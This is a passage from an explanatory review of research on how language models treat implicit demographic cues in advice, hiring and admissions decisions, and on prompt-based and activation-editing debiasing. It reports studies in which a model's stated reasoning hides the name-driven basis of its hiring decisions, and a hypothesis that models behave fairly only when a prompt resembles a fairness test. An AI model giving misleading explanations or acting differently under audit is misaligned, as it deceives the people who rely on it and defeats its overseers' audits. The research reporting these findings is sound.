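The models seem to have inferred little about the users. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, identified the user's ethnicity correctly in 68.4% of the conversations, but always guessing the largest group would have been correct in 73.2%. It beat that strategy only for gender and English proficiency. Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect the user's group from the internal activity of two smaller models. These did only slightly better than guessing. This result supports the low inference rates that Tonneau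 and colleagues found for chat history, and it doesn't depend on whether a model will name a group.

### Names in real ChatGPT conversations

Advice questions with one-word answers are only a small part of what people ask a chatbot. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) tested names on a much wider range of real requests. The researchers worked at OpenAI and could use private ChatGPT conversations. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, usually through its stored memory.

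The researchers generated new replies to the first message of a real conversation, with different names in memory. To protect users' privacy, they had GPT-4o compare two replies to the same message and judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. They did not tell GPT-4o which name had produced which reply. In an earlier version that included this information, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype.

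Two replies can also fit a stereotype by chance, so the score subtracts the pairs that fit it in reverse:

score = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that fit its reverse

One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time for a user named Ashley, but only 5% of the time for one named Anthony. If Ashley's figure is exactly 50%, a random pair of replies gives her education and him engineering 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the time, and the reverse 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5% of the time. If GPT-4o labels every such pair a harmful stereotype, the score is the difference, 45 points. The score would be zero if the name made no difference.

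OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), reports an overall rate of harmful stereotypes of about 0.1%, rising to about 1% in some domains with older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates, and requests to write a story produced stereotypes most often. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in the accuracy, clarity or general quality of the replies.

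The result is reassuring about obvious stereotypes linked to names, at least in the models of 2024. It is weaker evidence about race, because GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race. GPT-4o flagged fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes, but it may have missed some racial ones. The method would probably also miss the kind of bias that Tonneau and colleagues measured. A rater who sees one reply recommending $90,000 and another recommending $91,000 has no reason to call the difference a stereotype, even if one group consistently gets the lower figure.

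Eloundou and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, greatly reduced the biases linked to names, which are an implicit signal. Hofmann and colleagues, however, saw no clear improvement for dialect between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The two studies measured different things, but developers may find it easier to correct a model's response to names like Ashley, which signal gender clearly, than its response to dialect.

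## Hidden labels: logic puzzles and cultural traits

A name or a dialect signals a person's group, but it also conveys other information, such as social class or informality. Shafiei and colleagues tried to avoid this by making models deduce a person's group from a logic puzzle. The solution gives the same facts as a label, so in principle the two prompts differ only in how the model learns those facts.

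### The same dilemma with a label or a puzzle

The researchers adapted 100 everyday dilemmas and removed any hint of the people's race or gender. In one, a teacher has seen a colleague and close friend bullying students, and can stay silent or report it. Three annotators marked which option was better for the person described (here the bully) and agreed almost perfectly.

Each model answered the dilemmas in three forms. The neutral form gives no demographic information. The direct form gives the gender and race of four people, such as "man, Asian", and the model must assume that one of them is the bully and choose an option. The puzzled form replaces the list with clues such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian", which have only one solution. The main results come from the hardest puzzles.

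The measures count how often a model departs from its own neutral answer:

Favor = of the cases where the neutral answer was worse for the person, the share where the model switches to the better option

Against = of the cases where the neutral answer was better for the person, the share where the model switches to the worse option

Net = Favor − Against

Cue Visibility Gap = Net with labels − Net with puzzles

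For women, Ministral 8B had a Favor rate of 20.6% and an Against rate of 13.2% with labels, for a Net of +7.4 points. With puzzles, the rates were 16.9% and 22.7%, for a Net of −5.8 points. The model treated women better when the prompt stated their gender, with a gap of 7.4 − (−5.8) = 13.2 points.

When puzzles replaced labels, the Against rate rose by an average of 4.4 points across 13 models, while the Favor rate rose by only 0.9. Across all groups, Qwen3-VL 8B had the largest gap, at 10.6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 4.1. The gap was negative for three models, GPT-4o (−4.0), GPT-OSS-20B (−2.0) and Qwen3-235B (−0.4).

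Failed inferences can't explain the average shift, because the models almost always solved the puzzles. On the hard puzzles, 12 of the 13 models gave the correct race and gender for at least 93% of the people, and GPT-OSS-20B did so for 91%. Nearly all the remaining answers were unreadable rather than wrong. Failed inferences could therefore have removed at most about a tenth of a label's effect. They also couldn't have turned an advantage into a disadvantage, yet the average Net for women fell from +2.8 to −0.9.

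### Everyone did worse, including white men

Shafiei and colleagues describe the 4.4 points as a rise in harmful decisions, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. The Against rate covers only cases where the neutral answer favored the person, roughly a third of all cases. As a share of all decisions, switches against the person rose by about 1.5 points and switches in their favor by about 0.6. A decision against the person also isn't always bad. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas the person plays a bad role, so reporting the bullying teacher, for example, counts as a harmful decision.

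A more serious problem is that the shift affected every group. The researchers also ran a version that left out the text describing what would happen after each option. These are the average gaps in both versions:

| Group | Gap with consequences described (points) | Gap without them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Women | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Non-binary people | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Asian | 3.6 | −1.5 |
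| Black | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Hispanic | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Muslim | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| White | 2.9 | −1.7 |

In the main version, replacing labels with puzzles lowered Net by 2.9 points for white people and 3.3 points for Black people. Discrimination, measured as the difference between the two groups, hardly changed. Black people's Net was 0.9 points below white people's with labels and 1.3 points below with puzzles. Only Hispanic people fell clearly further behind white people, from 2.9 points below to 5.0.

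The version without consequences is better evidence of discrimination. In it, puzzles helped white and Asian people a little and hurt Black and Hispanic people, though averages over 100 dilemmas are imprecise. But it also weakens Shafiei and colleagues' argument that a general disturbance would raise the Favor and Against rates together, so a one-sided rise must come from hiding the label. In this version, the Against rate rose about 3.6 points and the Favor rate about 2.8, so the rise was not very one-sided.

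### Does a label look like a fairness test?

The paper calls its explanation performative compliance. Fairness tests and safety training usually state a person's group outright, so a model may learn to be careful only when it sees a label. Other researchers have directly tested the separate question of whether models can recognize an audit.

The refusals are the best support for this explanation. When the prompt contained labels, Command R7B failed to give a usable answer to 91.3% of the questions about what to do, compared with 0.3% when it contained hard puzzles. The researchers left the model out of their averages because it failed so often with labels. When asked whether a particular person could be the one described, Gemma 2 9B failed to give a usable answer 99.2% of the time with labels and 1.5% with puzzles. Labels evidently triggered safeguards in these two models that the puzzles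 did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. With labels, it answered every question about what to do, but with puzzles it failed to answer 9.4% of them.

Other results fit the explanation less well. If safety training causes the problem, the models with the most of it should have the largest gaps, because they have the most good behavior to lose. Shafiei and colleagues gave each model a rough safety training score based on public documents and found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. The puzzles also don't obviously look less like a fairness test, since they still contain words such as "woman" and "Asian", and the prompt includes an instruction to work out everyone's gender and race.

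The extra work of solving a puzzle might also disrupt a model's decision, whatever the puzzle is about. To test this, the researchers gave six models puzzles of the same form about favorite numbers and letters. The four people had names typical of their groups, such as Tanisha or Hiroshi, but no labels. In a separate variant, the models got the names without any puzzle. The table shows each model's average Net, in points.

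| Model | Labels | Demographic puzzle | Names and abstract puzzle | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.8 | −10.2 | −5.8 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11.4 | +8.2 | +10.4 | −17.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +7.6 | +1.5 | +10.1 | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.0 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −8.3 |
| Ministral 8B | +6.3 | −1.4 | −1.6 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | −5.0 | −16.0 | −14.4 | −22.3 |

For the three small models at the bottom of the table, an abstract puzzle lowered the Net at least 85% as much as a demographic one did. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that the burden of reasoning accounts for most of the gap in these models. For DeepSeek and Gemini, the abstract puzzle had little effect, so they attribute the gap to the missing label.

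The conclusion about DeepSeek and Gemini doesn't follow, because the abstract-puzzle prompts had no labels either. If these models behaved well only when the prompt included a label, their Net should have dropped in this condition too, but it fell by just 1 point for each. The models may have failed to infer the groups from the names, but in that case the control doesn't test the effect of labels. A better control would state each person's group and add the abstract puzzle. If the gap disappeared, the label would matter, and if it remained, the puzzle would be the cause.

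The variant with only names shows how unstable the measure is. Names lowered the Net relative to labels in nine of the 14 models, which the paper counts as confirmation. But names and puzzles moved the Net in the same direction in only eight of the 14, about what chance would produce. GPT-OSS-20B scored −1.8 with labels, +0.2 with puzzles and −27.1 with names. For Gemini 3 Flash, names alone lowered the Net by 29 points, and adding a puzzle about numbers and letters removed almost all of that drop. None of the proposed explanations predicts this. Rewording the question can change the Net as much. On a subset of 20 dilemmas, Gemma 2 9B's Net ranged from −29.7 to +13.4 across three wordings.

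So the experiment shows that models can change their decisions when they have to deduce a person's group instead of reading it, even if they deduce it correctly, but it doesn't establish that this happens because a stated label makes the prompt look like a fairness test.

### Traits instead of labels

Unlike logic puzzles, details of how people live appear in job applications and medical records. Vedula and colleagues use such details as cues in *ImplicitBBQ*, which adapts BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a widely used set of questions, and an Indian version of it.

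In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the correct answer is "Unknown". In the implicit version, they are Person A, who has smooth skin, and Person B, who has wrinkles. Each ambiguous question also has a version with enough information to answer it.

The researchers took 140 candidate traits from ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations between words. They asked 110 people to name the group each trait suggested, without giving them a list of groups. Ten of these people lived in India and judged the 16 traits about caste. The researchers kept a trait if agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was at least 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sixty traits passed, including praying namaz for Muslims and mentioning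 the Super Bowl for Americans.

No trait for race passed validation. Blue eyes, for example, did not reliably suggest a white person. The researchers therefore dropped race, so the results do not directly measure discrimination by race, the category that most audits of hiring and lending study. The remaining dimensions are age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status. The researchers checked what people infer from a trait, but not what the models inferred.

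Some of the traits are hardly implicit. The only one for Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, is "is outcast", which is insulting and close to a label. The traits for poverty include "is homeless" and "has no resources". Such wording may partly explain why caste and socioeconomic status had the highest bias scores when traits signaled the group.

### Why the bias was six times higher

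For an ambiguous question, any answer except "Unknown" is a guess. The bias score combines how often a model guesses with how often its guesses follow the stereotype:

bias score = share of questions guessed × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

A model that guesses on 80% of questions and follows the stereotype in 75% of its guesses scores 0.8 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.4. A model scores 0 if it always answers "Unknown" or if exactly half of its guesses follow the stereotype.

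Across eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the average score was 0.05 with labels and 0.31 with traits. All eight scored higher with traits, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score, 0.39.

Almost all of this difference comes from how often the models guessed instead of answering "Unknown". They guessed on about 13% of questions with labels and 73% with traits. The average scores imply that about 70% of the guesses fit the stereotype with labels and 71% with traits, so the guesses were about equally biased with either signal.

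This fits the idea that training has taught models to be cautious about stated groups, but the prompts also differed. With traits, the researchers told the model to answer from "the provided background characteristics and context", which sounds like an instruction to use the wrinkles as evidence. With labels, they mentioned only the context. As a control, they replaced the traits with irrelevant facts, such as owning a blue pen, and the models answered correctly at least 93% of the time. This rules out the layout of the prompt as the sole cause, but irrelevant facts give the models no basis for a guess. A closer comparison would have put "Person B is old" in the same background section.

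The three closed models did not show the sixfold difference. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score rose from 0.02 to 0.10, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell slightly, from 0.06 to 0.03, as did GPT-5-mini's, from 0.12 to 0.09. GPT-5-mini guessed much more often with traits, but its guesses went almost equally in both directions. When the text contained enough information to answer, the open-weight models' average score was close to zero with either signal. A screening tool that reads a detailed application may be closer to that situation than to the ambiguous one, although hiring decisions seldom have a single correct answer.

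### Mitigations for labels and for traits

Vedula and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompt: a safety instruction to avoid stereotypes, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and five worked examples with correct answers. The scores are averages for the open-weight models on ambiguous questions.

| Prompt | Bias with labels | Bias with traits | Reduction with traits |
|---|---|---|---|
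| Original | 0.05 | 0.31 | |
| Safety instruction | 0.03 | 0.13 | 59% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.04 | 0.13 | 57% |
| Worked examples | 0.02 | 0.06 | 79% |

All three reduced the bias from traits proportionally at least as much as the bias from labels, although the label scores are so low that rounding affects the comparison. Huijzer and Chen found a different pattern with the Dutch and English scenarios, where instructions seemed about three fifths as effective on names as on labels.

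However, the safety instruction not only asked for fairness but also told the model to respond "Unknown" if the context was ambiguous, which gives away the correct answer. The worked examples probably helped in a similar way, by showing when "Unknown" was the right reply. With these examples, the models guessed on only about 11% of questions, but more than three quarters of those guesses still fit the stereotype, so the models had learned to abstain without losing the association. An employer who needs a ranking of candidates can't accept "Unknown", so this improvement may not carry over to hiring.

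Even with worked examples, the average score was highest for caste, at 0.23, compared with about 0.09 for age and 0.04 or below for the other categories. Llama 3.3 70B still scored 0.56 on caste.

Step-by-step reasoning cut Qwen3 32B's score by 92% but slightly raised Phi-4-mini's, from 0.28 to 0.30. The models still guessed on about 44% of questions. Part of the average improvement is misleading because negative scores for gender offset positive ones elsewhere, including an average of about 0.46 for caste. Seven of the eight models ended up below zero for gender, meaning they favored the answer that contradicted the stereotype.

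### When reasoning reduces bias

To study reasoning, Apsel and Jones used the word-association test that Bai and colleagues had given GPT-4. They tested 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and ran each test 50 times. A score of 1 means every choice fit the stereotype, and 0 means no preference.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
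| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The average score fell by more than two thirds for Claude and for the OpenAI pair, but hardly changed for Gemini and Llama. The Claude result is cleaner evidence because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 may differ in ways other than reasoning.

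Apsel and Jones tested one possible explanation, that reasoning weakens all learned associations. They used words such as "restore" and "cause", which are neutral in themselves but tend to appear in positive or negative contexts. Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model. They suggest that reasoning lets a model apply values it learned in training, which cover stereotypes about race but not the connotations of "cause".

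In the study, reasoning also worked at least as well when first names signaled gender as when words such as "man" and "girl" stated it. With reasoning, Claude's score fell from 0.995 to 0.028 in the test of careers, which used names, and from 0.596 to 0.099 in the test of science, which used those words. However, the names identify gender very clearly, and the tests of racial stereotypes used the words "Black" and "White" rather than names.

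The two studies' results differ most clearly for Llama 3.3 70B. Vedula and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced its bias by 54%, while Apsel and Jones found no effect. The difference in prompts probably explains this. Vedula and colleagues asked the model to show its reasoning before answering. Llama has no setting that turns on hidden reasoning, so Apsel and Jones asked it to "think step by step", but in the same prompt they told it not to include any additional text. Llama therefore could not write out its reasoning, and on several stereotypes its average score was identical to three decimal places with and without the request.

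That explanation doesn't work for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the researchers did switch on its built-in reasoning. Its average combines large changes in both directions. The score for age stereotypes fell from 0.868 to 0.104, while the score for Islam rose from −0.020 to 0.200, an increase that could be due to chance. Reasoning can evidently change an audit's result greatly in some models. Gao, Jiang and Yan switched it off in the newer OpenAI models they tested for hiring, as did Tonneau and colleagues with GPT-5.2, so an employer who leaves it on may get different results.

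## Removing the bias: instructions to the model and edits to its internals

An employer whose screening model favors one group can tell it to ignore race and gender. A developer, or anyone else with a copy of the model, can instead alter the numbers it computes as it reads an application, so that race and gender have less influence on the answer. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) and *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested both methods. Instructions did poorly in both studies. Edits did better, but an edit learned from one signal of race did not always work on another.

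### Instructions that stop working

Karvonen and Marks gave models 111 real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each applicant. Names and pronouns signaled whether an applicant was Black or white and male or female. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another, from Tamkin and colleagues, also ruled out favoring historically disadvantaged groups. A third asked the model to look for hidden assumptions, and a fourth explained fair hiring at length.

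With plain prompts, the racial gap averaged over the four instructions was below 2 percentage points in all seven models. Gender gaps were mostly small too, though GPT-4o favored women by 3.8 points. The researchers then added to the prompts the employer's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and sometimes the job's location. When the prompt included Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favor of Black applicants rose from 1.9 points to 11.6. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet developed gaps of 6.6 to 8.9 points. The clear gaps all favored Black and female applicants.

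Part of the increase comes from measuring the gap in percentage points, which shrinks differences when acceptance rates are near 100%. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants with the plain prompt but only 40% with the Meta details. Its gap grew sixfold in percentage points but only roughly tripled in log odds, from about 0.17 to 0.49. The choice of scale can't explain the change in Gemma-3 12B, which went from a gap of 0.7 points in favor of white applicants to one of 10.3 points in favor of Black applicants.

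It is hard to predict which details will produce a gap. The gaps stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks deleted the remarks on Meta's page about wanting many different voices. When they asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the gaps shrank, although GPT-4o still favored Black applicants by almost 4 points. The gaps grew again when the prompt also told the model to accept only applicants in about the top 10%. No instruction was reliably the best. The one from Tamkin and colleagues held Mistral's gap to 4.1 points, compared with 13 to 15 for the other three, but it left a gap of 10.8 points with Gemini.

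All the published results with company details come from prompts that contained one of the four instructions. They show that a gap remained, but not how large it would have been without the instruction. The prompts were also only somewhat realistic, because they described company culture at length and included almost nothing about the job's requirements. Gerszberg and colleagues similarly found that neither of their two anti-bias prompts consistently reduced gender gaps.

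Post-training may be why the gaps favor Black and female candidates, which for race is the opposite of what the résumé experiments found among employers. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, compared ten models before and after post-training, using applicant profiles that stated race and gender. Post-training made the advantages of Black and female candidates about five times as large. It also made the models 3.4 to 4.5 times as responsive to qualifications, so much of the growth reflects how little the models had responded to anything in the profiles before. Even so, across 20 post-trained models, Black candidates were 8% more likely to be chosen than identical white candidates, and women were 13% more likely than identical men. If names trigger the same preferences, an instruction in the prompt has to counteract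 a bias that post-training strengthened.

### Explanations that never mention race

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether a model's written reasoning revealed the bias. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender in any condition with a significant gap.

They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning switched on, in a setting where it accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned either. In one example, Claude accepted Tamika Williams, reasoning that skills from a government career would transfer to a technology company. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

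Each explanation is plausible by itself. A recruiter who reads only Todd Baker's rejection has no reason to suspect that his name mattered, and would have to run the same résumé under another name to find out.

### Moving activations to a midpoint

A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of the activation that differs between groups and set it to a neutral value.

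They first ran each model on the hypothetical decisions from Tamkin and colleagues, with names signaling the group, and averaged the activations for each group at each layer. Call the averages for white and Black people *m*₁ and *m*₂. They subtracted one from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation *s*, so that numbers that always vary a lot would not dominate:

*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / *s*

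Dividing *d* by its own length gives a direction *u* of length 1. The position of any activation *v* along this direction is the dot product *v*·*u*, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The midpoint between the groups is:

*b* = (*m*₁·*u* + *m*₂·*u*) / 2

As the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) *u*

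Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that the averages are (9, 4) for white people and (1, 1) for Black people, and that the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The difference between the averages is (8, 3), and dividing by the standard deviations gives (4, 3). This has a length of 5, so *u* is (0.8, 0.6). The white average lies at 9 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 9.6 along this direction and the Black average at 1.4, so the midpoint is 5.5. An applicant at either average is 4.1 from the midpoint, and moving them to it along *u* changes (9, 4) to (5.72, 1.54) and (1, 1) to (4.28, 3.46).

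The edited activations are closer together but not identical, because the scaling turned *u* slightly away from the line that joins the two averages, and the edit changes nothing at right angles to *u*. The edit can therefore reduce the influence of race on a decision without deleting all information about race. Karvonen and Marks say they did not aim to delete all of it. They apply the edit for race and gender together, at every token and every layer. A simpler edit that set the position along *u* to zero, instead of to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give usable answers.

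Other edits can also change a model's output while leaving the group easy to detect. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports several that push Llama-2-7B from one gender toward the other. After three standard edits, new classifiers trained on the activations recovered the original gender 89% to 99% of the time, up from 78% before any edit. These edits had a different purpose from the midpoint edit, but they show why a change in output is weak evidence that the information is gone.

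### What the edit achieved and what it cost

To test the edit on a different signal, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line about membership in a college's alumni technology network. Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black, signaled a Black applicant. Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, signaled a white one. The table gives the racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Negative numbers favor Black applicants.

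| Model | Names, plain prompt | Names, Meta details | Same, with edit | Colleges, Meta details | Same, with edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | +0.6 | −7.6 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | −0.2 | −7.6 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | −0.5 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

Editing along a direction learned from names in invented scenarios therefore also reduced a gap that came from colleges on real résumés. This is the study's best evidence that the models were responding to race in the college line, which also conveys prestige and region. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also edited along an unrelated direction, to check whether any edit of the same size would shrink the gap.

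Some individual gaps are larger than the averages. With one of the four instructions, the edited Gemma-3 12B favored graduates of Georgetown and Emory by 4.5 points, though with only 111 résumés, that could be chance.

Most of the models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

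The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. In the Meta setting, Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of white applicants and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and about 67% of both afterward. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain why Gemma's acceptance rate rose above what either group had before. Mistral's rate fell from 46% to 33% for Black applicants and from 34% to 33% for white applicants. Since the gap can close whether acceptance rises or falls, an employer would need to check the acceptance rates as well.

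A model may carry the information that such an edit targets even when an audit finds no gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.3% of those with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. But inside the model, the average difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer until just before the end. When the researchers added a magnified copy of that difference to the middle layers, the model rejected nearly all the white applicants they tested whom it had previously approved. Applying the change in the opposite direction for rejected Black applicants produced few approvals. Because the difference was magnified up to forty times, the experiment shows that the information can affect a decision, not that it normally does. However, Gemma-3 12B is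 also one of the models in which company details produced a large gap, and those details may have led it to use the same information.

### A race subspace in two small models

Nguyen and Tan worked with much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit applicants to 20 American universities or hire them for 40 kinds of job. Each invented applicant had a typically Asian, Black, Latino or white name and a few qualifications, such as a grade average and a number of recommendation letters.

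To measure bias, the researchers gave the same qualifications to all four groups, counted each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and took the standard deviation of the four answers. The bias score is the average standard deviation over all applicants, multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes a decision, and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two.

The added fairness instructions were modeled on those of Tamkin and colleagues. The results for Gemma were bad, as the table shows (changes in acceptance are in percentage points).

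| Instruction to Gemma 2B | Bias, admissions | Change in acceptance | Bias, hiring | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | | 8.55 | |
| Do not discriminate | 19.60 | −25.2 | 20.34 | −20.3 |
| Discrimination is illegal and unethical | 23.07 | −13.4 | 20.63 | −36.0 |
| Affirmative action should have no bearing | 0.00 | −55.4 | 0.00 | −64.4 |
| Very important that demographics have no influence | 5.49 | −51.6 | 0.00 | −64.4 |

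The first two instructions increased the bias, and in hiring they more than doubled it. Gemma's bias scores of zero are no improvement, because it got them by rejecting everyone. Llama usually accepted nearly all applicants. The larger models that Karvonen and Marks tested did not accept or reject nearly everyone, so small models may handle added instructions badly.

Nguyen and Tan then looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions in the activation that together represent race. They used a method called distributed alignment search, which learns from pairs of applicants. Suppose Gemma accepts Scott and would have rejected the same application under the name Deandre. The method searches for directions such that copying only that part of Deandre's activation into Scott's turns the yes into a no. For a subspace *R*, the new activation is:

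new activation = (Scott's activation outside *R*) + (Deandre's activation inside *R*)

The best subspace for Gemma's admissions decisions had 500 dimensions out of 2,048, and these swaps produced the expected decision 85% of the time. To reduce bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's values inside the subspace with the average over all races. This cut Gemma's bias score in admissions from 13.54 to 5.75 and in hiring from 8.55 to 5.31.

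The edit was less successful with Llama. The bias score for admissions fell from 14.20 to 9.58, but the score for hiring rose from 26.79 to 37.84. Llama hired 83% of Asian applicants and 50% of white ones before the edit, and 20% of Asian applicants and 85% of white ones after it.

### The reversal when the prompt stated race

In another version of the admissions prompt, Nguyen and Tan removed the name and stated the applicant's race. They applied the subspace learned from names to this version. As a crude baseline, they also replaced the whole activation at the same point with an average over many applicants, without trying to isolate race. These are the percentages that Gemma admitted, with the bias scores:

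| Prompt and edit | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 58.00 | 49.75 | 51.75 | 62.00 | 13.54 |
| Name, subspace averaged | 59.50 | 62.75 | 61.75 | 57.50 | 5.75 |
| Race stated | 68.00 | 57.00 | 70.75 | 18.75 | 22.32 |
| Race stated, subspace averaged | 73.25 | 76.25 | 78.25 | 68.75 | 4.83 |
| Race stated, whole activation averaged | 71.50 | 70.00 | 74.50 | 63.25 | 5.05 |

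Gemma admitted white applicants at the highest rate of any group when names signaled race, but at the lowest rate, by a wide margin, when race was stated. Auditors would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether Gemma favored white applicants, depending on whether they used only names or only labels.

Most of the reversal comes from the label "White", which lowered the admission rate by 43 points compared with white names, while the other labels raised it by 7 to 19 points. The paper doesn't explain this. Post-training may have led the model to avoid favoring someone described as white. The model may also have responded to how unusual the sentence was, because applications rarely mention that a person is white. A version with neither a name nor a race would have shown whether the label "White" lowered an applicant's chances or the other labels raised theirs.

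The edit reduced the bias for stated race by 78%, but averaging the whole activation, which had barely helped with names, reduced it almost as much. The improvement is therefore no evidence that the subspace learned from names also represents stated race.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from stated race to names, worked better. Editing a subspace learned from stated race reduced the bias score for names from 12.04 to 4.41, while averaging the whole activation raised it to 20.71. The subspace edit also increased admissions by about 12 points, but it transferred better than the paper's pessimistic summary suggests.

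### Why one edit carried over and the other did not

The two results are compatible because Karvonen and Marks tested transfer from names to colleges, both implicit signals, while Nguyen and Tan tested transfer from names to stated race. Nobody has tried the midpoint edit on stated race or the subspace edit on colleges. Both results would follow if models handle all implicit signals alike and explicit labels separately.

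The models in the first study were also larger, with 12 to 27 billion parameters compared with 2 or 3 billion in the second. A larger model may have a more general representation of race that many signals activate. Neither study varied size while keeping the method the same, so this explanation is untested.

The difference in methods may matter more. The midpoint edit changes one direction for race at every layer and every token, while the subspace edit changes 500 directions at a single layer and only at the last token. Distributed alignment search chooses directions by whether they change the decision in a particular task, so it may pick up features of that task along with race. The midpoint edit uses only the average difference between groups, whatever the decision. This is also untested, because neither team applied both methods to the same model.

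The training data could have a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks learned their directions from a wide range of decisions, while Nguyen and Tan used a single prompt and changed only its details. Nguyen and Tan's results offer some support for this explanation. When they presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, the edit learned from ordinary sentences made Gemma reject about 95% or more of applicants in every group, even though names still signaled race. So changes other than the signal can also make a subspace edit fail. However, the admissions subspace did work on the hiring task, whose prompt has much the same form. Learning the subspace from many differently worded prompts would test the explanation directly.

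Some evidence from inside other models suggests that labels and indirect cues do work differently. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using sentences from clinical notes that either stated a patient's race or only mentioned a language or country. The neurons (individual units in the model) most closely aligned with race for each type of sentence only partly overlapped. Those for stated race tended to correspond to words such as "African" and "Asian", and those for indirect cues to places such as Haiti, Russia and Vietnam.

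Hu and colleagues then asked the models to guess a patient's race from indirect cues and changed the neurons behind the most common mistakes. Changing the neurons for stated race corrected more of the mistakes than changing those for indirect cues. This resembles Nguyen and Tan's finding that an edit learned from labels worked on names. But the models had to answer with a race, which would naturally involve the neurons for racial labels. Those neurons may matter less in a hiring decision, where the answer is yes or no.

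Neither 2025 study tried its edit on dialect, the signal for which Hofmann and colleagues saw no clear improvement from human feedback.

### Deleting names before screening

Employers who use a commercial model over the internet can't edit its activations, but they can delete names from an application before sending it to the model. This removes whatever a name conveys, including class and age, and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. But in the college test, a single line about an alumni network still produced a gap of 7.6 points in both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B after names were removed, between two thirds and three quarters of the gap with names. Employers could delete colleges too, but they would lose information about education.

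Hobbies, volunteering and languages can also signal a person's group when a résumé has no name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added such details to 100 invented, nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore to suggest that the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. The models they tested identified both ethnicity and gender with high accuracy. Languages were enough to identify ethnicity, while the models inferred gender mostly from activities and hobbies, such as building computers or baking.

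The résumés of Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best across 18 models, and those of Malay and Indian women did worst. Some of the résumé details may be relevant to a job, since a robotics club can suggest technical skill. But when the only difference was the languages listed, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested this way. Asking for a short explanation before the decision slightly increased the average difference between the best and worst groups, though the effects in individual models were mixed.

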